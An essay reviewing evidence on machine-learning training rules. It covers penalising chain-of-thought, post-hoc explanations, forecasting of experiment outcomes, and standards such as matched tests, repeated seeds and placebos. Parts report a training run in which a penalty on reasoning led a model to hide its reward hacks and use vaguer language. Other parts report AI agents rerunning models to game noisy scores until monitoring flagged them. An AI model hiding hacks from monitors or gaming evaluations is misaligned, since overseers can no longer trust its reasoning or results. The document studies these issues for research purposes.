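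Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often mentions a plan to exploit the grader. One rule is to penalise such plans, because they show bad intentions that a check of the final answer might miss. The opposite rule is to leave the reasoning alone so that it stays informative. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that when training pressure is light, penalties based on a monitor of the reasoning can make agents more capable and better aligned, which supports the first rule in that case.

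Google reported in October 2026 what happened when training put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model:

- words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent
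- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only 10%, from 89 to 80. Words related to hacking fell by more than half, so the model may have moved to vaguer language even where it still disclosed the hack. Someone who counted those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by as much, when it had probably risen by a quarter.

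In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. It doesn't show whether the penalty also affected how often the model hacked, because the comparison Cheng quotes covers only what the model wrote. The hacking might have increased anyway, as it often does when a grader has flaws.

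The effect may differ in size for other developers' models. Cheng points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which would make it easier for them to satisfy a penalty by leaving things out.

Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible if a light penalty on reasoning mostly changes what a model does and a heavier one mostly changes what it writes in its reasoning. A developer would then need to know how heavy the penalty can be before its effect shifts, and couldn't tell from the reasoning alone, which looks cleaner in both cases. Google could tell the difference because it also examined the solutions. But a developer who can check solutions reliably could penalise the hacks themselves and would have less need to penalise the reasoning.

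## How often did the explanation come after the result?

Researchers who publish a training rule nearly always explain why it works, but they seldom say whether they thought of the explanation before or after they saw the result. This matters because an explanation thought of afterwards might have fitted the opposite result just as well.

Nobody seems to have counted how often explanations in machine learning come after the results. The closest evidence is researchers' own accounts of how they found a rule, and studies of how well people and AI models predict the results of experiments.

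### Why a count is difficult

Psychologists call the disguised form of this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) quotes a 1998 article by Kerr, who defined it as presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as though it had come first. If this is done well, readers can't detect it from the paper. *Publication Bias* (2021), which examines software engineering experiments, describes significance tests run without any stated hypotheses as one warning sign, but they can't confirm that anyone formed a hypothesis after seeing the results.

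*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) and the failure to separate explanation from speculation as recurrent trends in deep learning. It suggests that intense competition encourages HARKing. This is an informed opinion, and the paper doesn't measure how often HARKing happens.

Researchers also disagree about how much harm a late explanation does. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) invalidates any statistical test of the hypothesis. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* argues instead that an explanation devised after the result affects the theory but not the false positive rate.

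The two papers may describe different practices. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, HARKing in machine learning can mean trying various ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. Suppose a team tries ten changes that have no effect, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will seem to gain about 1.5 points on average. Picking the best score creates that false gain, and explaining it doesn't make it larger. But the explanation gives readers a theory about an effect that doesn't exist, which was Kerr's main concern.

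Some researchers say openly that they came up with their explanation after seeing the result. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) distinguishes disclosing this from concealing it. A reader who knows that an explanation came after the result can treat it as a guess that still needs a test.

### What five papers say about the order

Five papers on the training rules discussed earlier describe the order in different ways:

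| Rule | Where the direction came from | The paper's words | What the team explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning (Wu, Zhou and colleagues) | Predicted from a derivation | "Building on this insight" | Lower accuracy on factual questions |
| *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues) | Surprising result, then explained | "We surprisingly find" | The gain itself, and where it disappears |
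| FocalPO (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | Prompted by an earlier finding | "empirically finds" | Little |
| More weight on hard problems (Heckel and colleagues) | Prompted by an observation | "Motivated by the observation" | Why the gain came late in training |
| Entropy minimisation (Gao and colleagues) | Predicted from two assumptions | "two direct and simple assumptions" | Falling scores after about ten updates |

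Four of the five teams present the direction of their rule as one they had a reason for beforehand. But four of the five explained an important part of their results only after seeing it, usually the part about when the rule stops working.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues write that their method "unexpectedly" lowered accuracy on factual questions, but they could have predicted this because the method gives unlikely words less weight. They had derived the direction of the rule but apparently hadn't used the derivation to work out where the rule would fail.

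Heckel and colleagues present their explanation of the late gain as a guess, introducing it with "We hypothesize the following explanation". They are less clear about a set of mathematics problems on which their weights made no difference. They call this result "somewhat expected", but their reason rests on success rates they could have known only once the run was under way.

An explanation that comes after the result can also conflict with other results in the same paper. Gao and colleagues found that entropy minimisation skewed the distribution of their models' raw scores for possible next words to the right, while reinforcement learning shifted it to the left. They conclude that a rightward shift helps a model and a leftward one harms it. But when they applied reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation, the skewness fell from 1.54 to 1.47, a leftward shift, and performance improved,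 contrary to their conclusion.

FocalPO has the rule that most clearly follows from an earlier finding, but its exact formula came partly from trial and error. Liu, Yu and colleagues first wrote the weight as (1 − p)^(−γ), where p is the model's probability for the right ranking. They replaced it with p^γ as an approximation, and they report in a footnote that training with the first version often made the gradient impossible to compute.

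The published order may differ from the order of discovery. Papers usually put theory before experiments, so a team that found a useful weight by accident could derive it later and still present the derivation first. A team may also exaggerate its surprise, since a surprising result sounds more important. The five papers were chosen because they bear on disputes about direction, so they can't show how common any of these patterns is.

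### How well experts predict results

Another approach is to ask whether researchers could have predicted the results. If experts can't tell in advance which of two ideas will work, they probably came up with many of their convincing explanations afterwards, or guessed right by luck.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and the better idea was the one that won on more benchmarks. The team recruited 25 researchers in language processing and assigned each of 45 pairs to five of them. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and wrote down a reason for their choice.

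The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what chance would give. The experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which is only weak evidence that they shared a view of what works, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact, and these experts together scored 60%. This isn't evidence of skill, because the best of five people tossing coins for nine pairs would average 69%. But with only 45 pairs, the experts could still be moderately better than chance, and nine minutes is less than a researcher would spend on an idea before building it. The experts also tended to overrate ideas with more complicated mathematics, which is a reason to be careful with training rules that come with an impressive derivation.

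A language model fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers did better, choosing correctly on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Its accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, which suggests it wasn't just picking the newer one, although new methods usually beat old ones in published papers. It was also right on 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects (63.6%). So the descriptions contained clues about which idea would win that the experts missed.

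### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared what reviewers thought of an idea with what they thought of the finished project. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea to carry out, 19 of them written by experts and 24 by an AI model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the projects out of 10:

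| Measure | Human ideas, before / after | AI ideas, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 / 4.90 | 5.78 / 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 / 4.48 | 5.65 / 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 / 4.78 | 6.00 / 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 / 3.97 | 5.38 / 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be clearly more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower, although with 43 projects that difference could be chance. The effectiveness score for human ideas barely changed, so the second group of reviewers wasn't simply stricter. The AI's proposals seem to have made its ideas look more effective than they were.

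Average scores for the human ideas were stable, but reviewers had not necessarily judged each idea well. Si and colleagues report that scores from before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and that the correlation for excitement was negative for the AI's ideas. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because only a few people reviewed each project. Still, ranking the proposals by how promising they looked would have revealed little about how the projects turned out.

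### Does learning from explanations help?

Wen and colleagues also tested late explanations more directly. They had GPT-4.1 write reasons for choosing one idea over the other, kept only those that ended with the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. This filtering is much like explaining a known result, because the actual outcome determines which reasons are kept.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did something similar with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. They used reasons written by GPT-5 and, separately, researchers' explanations from their own papers. They say such explanations often consist of insights gained only after the results are known.

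| Training | GPT-4.1 (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B (Mule and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| Outcomes only | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| AI-written reasons that reached the right answer | 48.0% | 25.5% |
| Explanations from the papers | not tested | 37.5% |

Both teams asked about each pair once in each order and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, so GPT-4.1 did better than the "random guessing" that Wen and colleagues describe.

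Both models learned a great deal from outcomes and almost nothing from AI-written reasons. If a model is little better than chance at choosing, many of the reasons that led it to the right answer will have done so by luck. The papers' own explanations helped somewhat, but the comparison is unfair to them because Mule and colleagues had only 170 pairs with such explanations and more than 10,000 with outcomes alone.

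Reasoning became more useful with reinforcement learning, in which the model had to commit to an answer and was then scored on whether it was right. Versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote out their reasons reached about 71% accuracy after this training, against 61% for GPT-5. But an accurate prediction doesn't show that the reason given for it is sound. The version that did best on pairs from other fields, and on Wen and colleagues' test set, often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither description contained a date.

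### Predicting changes to a training program

Earlier experiments tested whether models could choose between published ideas, while experiments in 2026 tested whether they could predict what a particular change would do. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose changes to working solutions for eight small prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. Half the time, the model was asked for a change that would improve the score. The other half, it was asked for one that would worsen the score but that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith, and it had to give the motivation a supporter would offer. The model then made the change and ran it.

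| Model that proposed the change | Meant to improve the score, and did | Meant to worsen the score, but improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% |

The models could therefore write a respectable motivation for a change they predicted wouldn't help, and their predictions were usually right. A reader who sees only the motivation in a paper misses that prediction, which the motivation was designed to hide.

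In one exception, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights at one stage of a dog-breed classifier and predicted that this would lower the score. The motivation was that a simpler starting point suits a task with few labelled photographs per breed. The change improved the score by one standard deviation of the score changes on that task. A researcher who had found the gain first could have used the same motivation to explain it.

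Bansal and colleagues then showed each change, with its code, to five AI models and asked them to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and the worst did so for 69%. Based on the rates in the table, always predicting no improvement would have been right about 57% of the time. Opus 5.5's predictions explained about half of the variation in how much the score changed, and every model underestimated the large effects. For example, Opus 5.5 predicted that label smoothing would do slight harm on a leaf-classification task, but the actual harm was almost four times as large.

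These figures come from small tasks and a single run of each change, so some of the errors may come from noise in the results rather than bad predictions. *TasteVal* (2026), which had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, estimated this noise by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Even a perfect predictor would miss by at least a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next.

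In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models knowledge drawn from past experiments in the same setting. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results rose by 0.27. Adding this knowledge could improve the ranking of new changes more than switching models or increasing the reasoning effort.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) distinguishes between describing a part of the training process, programming it, and predicting its effect on a training run. A model can do the first two well without being able to do the third. Given fewer than a thousand recorded runs, a model with 2 billion parameters became as good as Claude Opus 5 at predicting how the loss would fall. Models were much worse at predicting failures and the course of rewards in reinforcement learning, which researchers also write up least often. This makes it particularly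 hard to choose between a rule and its opposite, because a failed attempt at one rule is evidence that supporters of the other would need.

### Two rules from one automated project

An Anthropic project in 2026 produced two training rules that partly conflict, each with its own explanation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on training a strong model with labels from a much weaker one. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

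Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

One method, MDL Curriculum, scored 0.68. It trains first on the half of the examples whose labels the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The explanation is that confident labels have a lot of signal and little noise. Another method, Overlap Density, scored 0.75. It keeps only half of the examples, and one of its selection criteria favours labels of moderate confidence. The explanation in its code is that very confident labels encourage shortcuts and very uncertain ones are noise.

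Both methods mark down labels that the weak model is unsure about, because "moderate" confidence here peaks at 89%. They disagree about the labels it is most confident in. MDL Curriculum trains early on a label with 99% confidence, while the criterion in Overlap Density scores that label no higher than one with 67%.

The scores don't show which explanation is right. Overlap Density also depends on whether a label fits the strong model's representation of the example, whether similar examples have the same label, and how common such examples are. Any of these could account for its score. The agents could also submit to the test as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best, so a difference of 0.07 may mean little. One method that the human researchers tuned also trained on confident labels, but it recovered no more than 0.23, so favouring confident labels is unlikely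 to be the whole reason MDL Curriculum worked.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried having the AI write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but this worked much worse than giving the agents vague directions and letting them try ideas in small tests as they went. They attribute this partly to the many ideas that "sound principled in the abstract" but proved ineffective. They don't say how many there were, and the remark comes from development runs that they did not repeat at full scale.

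Some ideas that had worked also did less well, or not at all, elsewhere. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but 0.47 on programming. Another recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programming. The team attributes this to the method's reliance on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poorer for code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was within the noise. The team suspects it asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. Both explanations came after the results.

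Automated projects make it easier to study whether an explanation came before or after the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only their successes, while the agents' logs record failed ideas by default. If the agents also write down their reasons before each run, researchers could count from the logs how often a reason came first and how often it was right.

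## What evidence settles which direction is right?

When a rule beats ordinary training, the gain may come from longer update steps, a lucky run, a quirk of one model or the cause the researchers had in mind. Seven standards of evidence can help distinguish these explanations. The later standards are stronger, but they depend on the earlier ones. For example, recording a prediction in advance helps little if a single noisy run decides whether it came true.

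### Testing both directions fairly

Settling the direction requires a matched test, which trains one model with the rule, one with its opposite and one with a neutral version, all on the same data. If the rule and its opposite both beat the neutral version, the direction can't be the reason for the improvement. If one does better than neutral and the other does worse, the direction probably matters. The rule and its opposite must also be equally strong, which they were not in FocalPO's test.

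Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each version, because changing the weights also changes the size of the updates. In the earlier example of an answer with 100 tokens, weighting by p cuts the total push to 45% of its usual size, and weighting by 1 − p cuts it to 55%. With a simple optimiser, either rule would also act like a roughly halved learning rate. Adam cancels most of a constant change in size, but not one that develops during training, as Weber and colleagues found with easy-first ordering. Researchers should try the same list of learning rates for every version, since a rule tested at more learning rates is more likely to do well by chance.

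*Reasoning or Memorization?* compares correct, coin-toss and inverted rewards on arithmetic problems generated from random numbers and operations, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Coin-toss rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The model quickly lost its ability when trained with inverted rewards, which reinforced only wrong answers. The direction of the reward clearly mattered. A different learning rate might have steadied the coin-toss runs, but it is very unlikely that it would have made rewarding wrong answers work.

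### Running the test often enough

The AIME competition, which many of these studies use as a benchmark, has 30 problems. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem and answers each once, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 13 points, so one rule would have to beat the other by about 25 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

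Repeated tests of one model usually vary less than the coin-toss formula predicts, because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten repeats, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with the 8.3 points the formula gives. The measured variation was still large enough to mislead, and the paper recommends at least ten repeats on tests this small.

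They then retested models that other teams had made by training this DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%. Its lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. Open-RS2 averaged 31.3%, and its lead of 2.6 points is less than one standard error. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests.

More repeats do not remove every source of error. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's score could differ by up to 8 points between computer clusters and by up to 15 points between sampling temperatures. A team therefore can't safely compare its own rule's score with one copied from someone else's paper.

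Repeating the test also measures only how much one finished model's score varies. Comparing training rules requires repeating the training as well, because a different random seed produces a different model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five programs 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that reliable median scores required roughly 50 to 100 runs. Researchers at the time usually trained each program 3 to 10 times.

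In published results, a program called CURL had seemed better than an older one called DER, but the team's new runs strongly favoured DER. CURL's published score came from a procedure that picks out maximum scores. When the team scored DER the same way, DER came out far above CURL's published figure. The peak scores that Gao and colleagues reported for entropy minimisation have a similar bias.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval and averaging only the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme runs have little influence. Researchers still use both, for example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025).

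Several of the gains described in earlier sections are about one point. If scores also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, researchers need about 16 runs of each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, and about 63 runs of each for the same chance of detecting a half-point gain.

### Using other models and a placebo

More runs don't help if the model itself is unusual. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with five kinds of reward, some of which carried little or no information about the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with all five:

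| What the reward reinforced | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Correct rewards raised scores by about 29 points, but that was only about 8 points more than the coin-toss reward, which serves as a placebo. On two OLMo models, only correct rewards produced significant gains. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that had worked well on Qwen models and found that they often had no effect on other model families.

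A suitable placebo for a weighting rule would assign the same set of weights to examples at random. Jin and colleagues did something similar and found that ignoring randomly chosen tokens gave almost the same one-try score as ignoring tokens chosen by covariance.

Other researchers soon disputed why the placebo had worked. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes its success to leaked test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. These results and the failure of coin-toss rewards on fresh arithmetic problems are good evidence that memory contributed to the gains. But a model can also improve by changing how it writes solutions, which might help less with plain arithmetic than with MATH-500's varied problems.

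Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler objection that the comparison started from too low a score. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without reinforcement learning, about 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. If 64.3% is the fairer starting point, coin-toss rewards added between 6 and 7 points, and correct rewards added about 14.

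Shao and colleagues traced the coin-toss gains to clipping, which favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, the gains did not appear within 650 steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, but there performance often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in those runs. Shao and colleagues mention that runs without clipping vary so much that accuracy can rise or fall by chance, so too few runs may explain much of the disagreement.

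Chen, Li and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in a distilled Llama model, which was trained on a stronger model's answers. They conclude that leaked problems can't explain the gains. But they also report signs that both the original Llama and the stronger model were trained on MATH-500. They point out that a smaller Qwen model, which may also have been trained on the problems, did not improve much. This shows that leaked problems aren't enough to produce a gain, but it doesn't show that a gain can occur without them.

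A placebo is still necessary when researchers test a second model family. The large coin-toss gain in *Probe with Participation Trophies* came from an OLMo-2 model. Training on random tokens had a very different effect without the maths instruction, and the same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using both several model families and meaningless rewards as controls.

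### Changing the supposed cause

A fair test with many runs and a placebo can show that a rule works without showing why. To test an explanation, researchers can change the supposed cause directly and see whether the benefit changes too.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues did this for batch normalization, one of the most widely used techniques in deep learning, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). Batch normalization rescales the inputs to a layer so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across each batch. Its inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, argued that it works by keeping those inputs stable. Without it, each update to the earlier layers changes the inputs to the later layers, which then have to keep readjusting.

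Santurkar and colleagues kept batch normalization but made the inputs unstable by adding random noise after each normalization layer. The noise's average and spread changed at every step. The inputs became less stable than in an ordinary network without batch normalization, yet the noisy network learned almost as well as the normalized one without noise and much better than the ordinary one. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from learning at all, so the disturbance was not trivial.

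They also tested a broader version of the explanation by measuring how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalization didn't reduce that change, and sometimes increased it, so stable inputs are not the reason the technique works.

The failure of one explanation doesn't prove the next one. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters move, which makes larger steps safe. They supported this with measurements and theorems, and found similar smoothing with other forms of normalization that worked about as well. This is weaker evidence than the noise experiment, because they did not remove the smoothness and check whether the benefit disappeared. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the case against the original explanation but suggests another possible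 cause, that batch normalization separates the length of a layer's weights from their direction.

Shao and colleagues tested part of their own explanation in a similar way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run the code, and nearly every kind of training they tried made this more common. So they forced the untrained model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

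They also did the opposite and gave no reward to any answer that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping, as their explanation predicts. But the reward for selected wrong answers still helped about as much as before on MATH-500, so writing code can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers could test the rules in earlier sections the way Li, Qiu and colleagues did when they corrupted the labels of a science quiz.

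### Predicting where the rule reverses

An explanation based on a moderator should predict new results as well as fit old ones. To test it, researchers name the condition they think decides which rule wins, predict the winner on each side of it, and then compare both rules on both sides. If each comparison were a coin toss, they would get both predictions right by luck one time in four. With four comparisons, they would get all of them right one time in sixteen. If people already expect a different rule to win on each side, the chance of getting both right by luck rises to one in two, because they only have to guess which rule wins on which side.

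Sorscher and colleagues' work on data pruning came close to this standard. The idea that stronger models should give unlikely words less weight still needs such a test.

Chen, Li and colleagues predicted that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't. They tested this on a distilled Llama model, which was stronger than the Llama models that had got worse in earlier work, and on a smaller Qwen model. The Llama model improved, and the Qwen model did not gain much.

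The result is weaker than it looks. The distilled Llama differs from ordinary Llama models in its training as well as its strength, and it had a much higher limit on answer length than the Qwen models. Shao and colleagues had also found that the small Qwen model improved with random rewards, though slowly.

The theory behind the prediction also doesn't explain why random rewards should improve a model that is usually right. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With correct rewards and no division by the standard deviation, the correct answers have a total advantage of 12 × 4 / 16, or 3. According to the team's formula, random rewards reduce this by 3 on average, to zero. The same is true if only 4 of the 16 are correct. The team also proves that wrongly rewarded answers cause a smaller share of the loss when a model is usually right, but the loss still cancels the whole advantage on average.

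### Recording the reasons before the results

A time-stamped record can show that an explanation came before the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes an Anthropic project that kept such records for 1,601 training methods.

AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper giving the motivation, loss, data and training settings, but no results. The system froze the paper and showed it unchanged beside the score after the method had run. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Each method then had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

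The agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. The best methods closed from 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore also used tests that the agents had never seen. For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest public score beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose one leading method for each behaviour and tested it with Petri, in which another AI model invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. Petri is a fairer test of those methods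 than the hidden benchmark, because nobody had used its results to choose them.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same model hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One rerun reached the top three for its behaviour, but none became a reported method. A human researcher who tries several random seeds and publishes the best result does much the same thing, usually without a log that would reveal it.

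The tests for side effects were less sensitive. A method failed only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and with these sample sizes a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The project also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

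Recording a reason before the result doesn't show that the reason is true. Each behaviour had about 150 methods, each with a recorded reason, and the winning method's reason will look confirmed even if it had nothing to do with the result. The agents could also read the scores of earlier methods, so a reason recorded before one result might have been written to explain the previous one. The example papers describe what a method should achieve, but not what would happen if someone reversed it. A more useful record would include predicted scores for the rule, its opposite and a neutral version, and researchers would then check all the predictions, including those for failed methods.

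Complete records can still help researchers correct a tempting explanation. In this project, more complicated methods tended to score higher, but the link weakened or reversed when Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared methods from the same stage of a run. Complexity itself may have contributed little to the scores, since later methods were both more complicated and better.

### Testing at larger scale

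A rule that works on a small model may fail or reverse on a large one, and most developers who would use it care about large models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied their chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvements on the hidden benchmarks remained. In several cases, the larger model also came from a different family, which makes the result more convincing.

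But they compared each method only with no training. If reversing a method would also have helped on the larger model, this test would not show it. Researchers need to run both directions at several sizes, with learning rates chosen separately for each, to find out whether the better direction depends on size. These models differ in size by a factor of 4.7, but they have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

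In the project's one test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data over about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This shows that an AI agent can find useful training data for a strong model, but not that methods found on small models would work on a strong one, because the agent started a new search and could change only the data.

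### Does a working rule need an explanation?

A developer might object that only the results matter. Batch normalization supports this view, because engineers got good results from it for years while many believed an explanation of why it worked that turned out to be wrong. A team that can test both directions on its own model and data should trust that test over any theory.

The explanation matters when a team can't run the test, for example because it can afford to train its largest model only once. The team then has to judge whether its situation is like the one where the rule worked. If extra weight on hard examples helped because there were too many easy ones, the team should count its easy examples. If the extra weight helped by making the update steps longer, the team could raise the learning rate instead.

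A wrong explanation can also lead people to rule out good alternatives. Some of the normalization methods that Santurkar and colleagues tested made the layers' inputs less stable than in an ordinary network, but worked about as well as batch normalization. Anyone who believed that batch normalization worked because it made inputs more stable would have had a reason not to try them.

### What a small laboratory can afford

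Recording a prediction takes almost no effort, and a matched test on a small model can take little compute. Suppose a laboratory compares a rule, its opposite, a neutral version and a placebo. It tries four learning rates for each, then runs each version five more times at its best rate, for a total of 36 training runs. Repeating everything on a second model family doubles that to 72. At half an hour per run, as in the Anthropic project, all 72 would take 36 hours on one GPU.

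The five new runs matter because the run that selected the learning rate may have been lucky. Even so, five runs per version can detect only large effects, of about two standard deviations or more. A laboratory that expects a smaller effect could test on more problems and collect several answers to each, which reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs. If the effect is still too small to detect, the laboratory should report that it couldn't tell which direction was better.

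Testing a supposed cause need not take much compute either. Santurkar and colleagues ran their noise experiment on a standard network and small photographs. Testing a predicted reversal takes roughly twice the compute of a matched test, because both rules have to run under both conditions.

Two of the standards may be out of reach. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so dozens of runs are unrealistic on such benchmarks. Most small laboratories cannot train a very large model even once, but they can test both directions at three or four smaller sizes and publish a prediction for the next size up, which a company with more computers could check.
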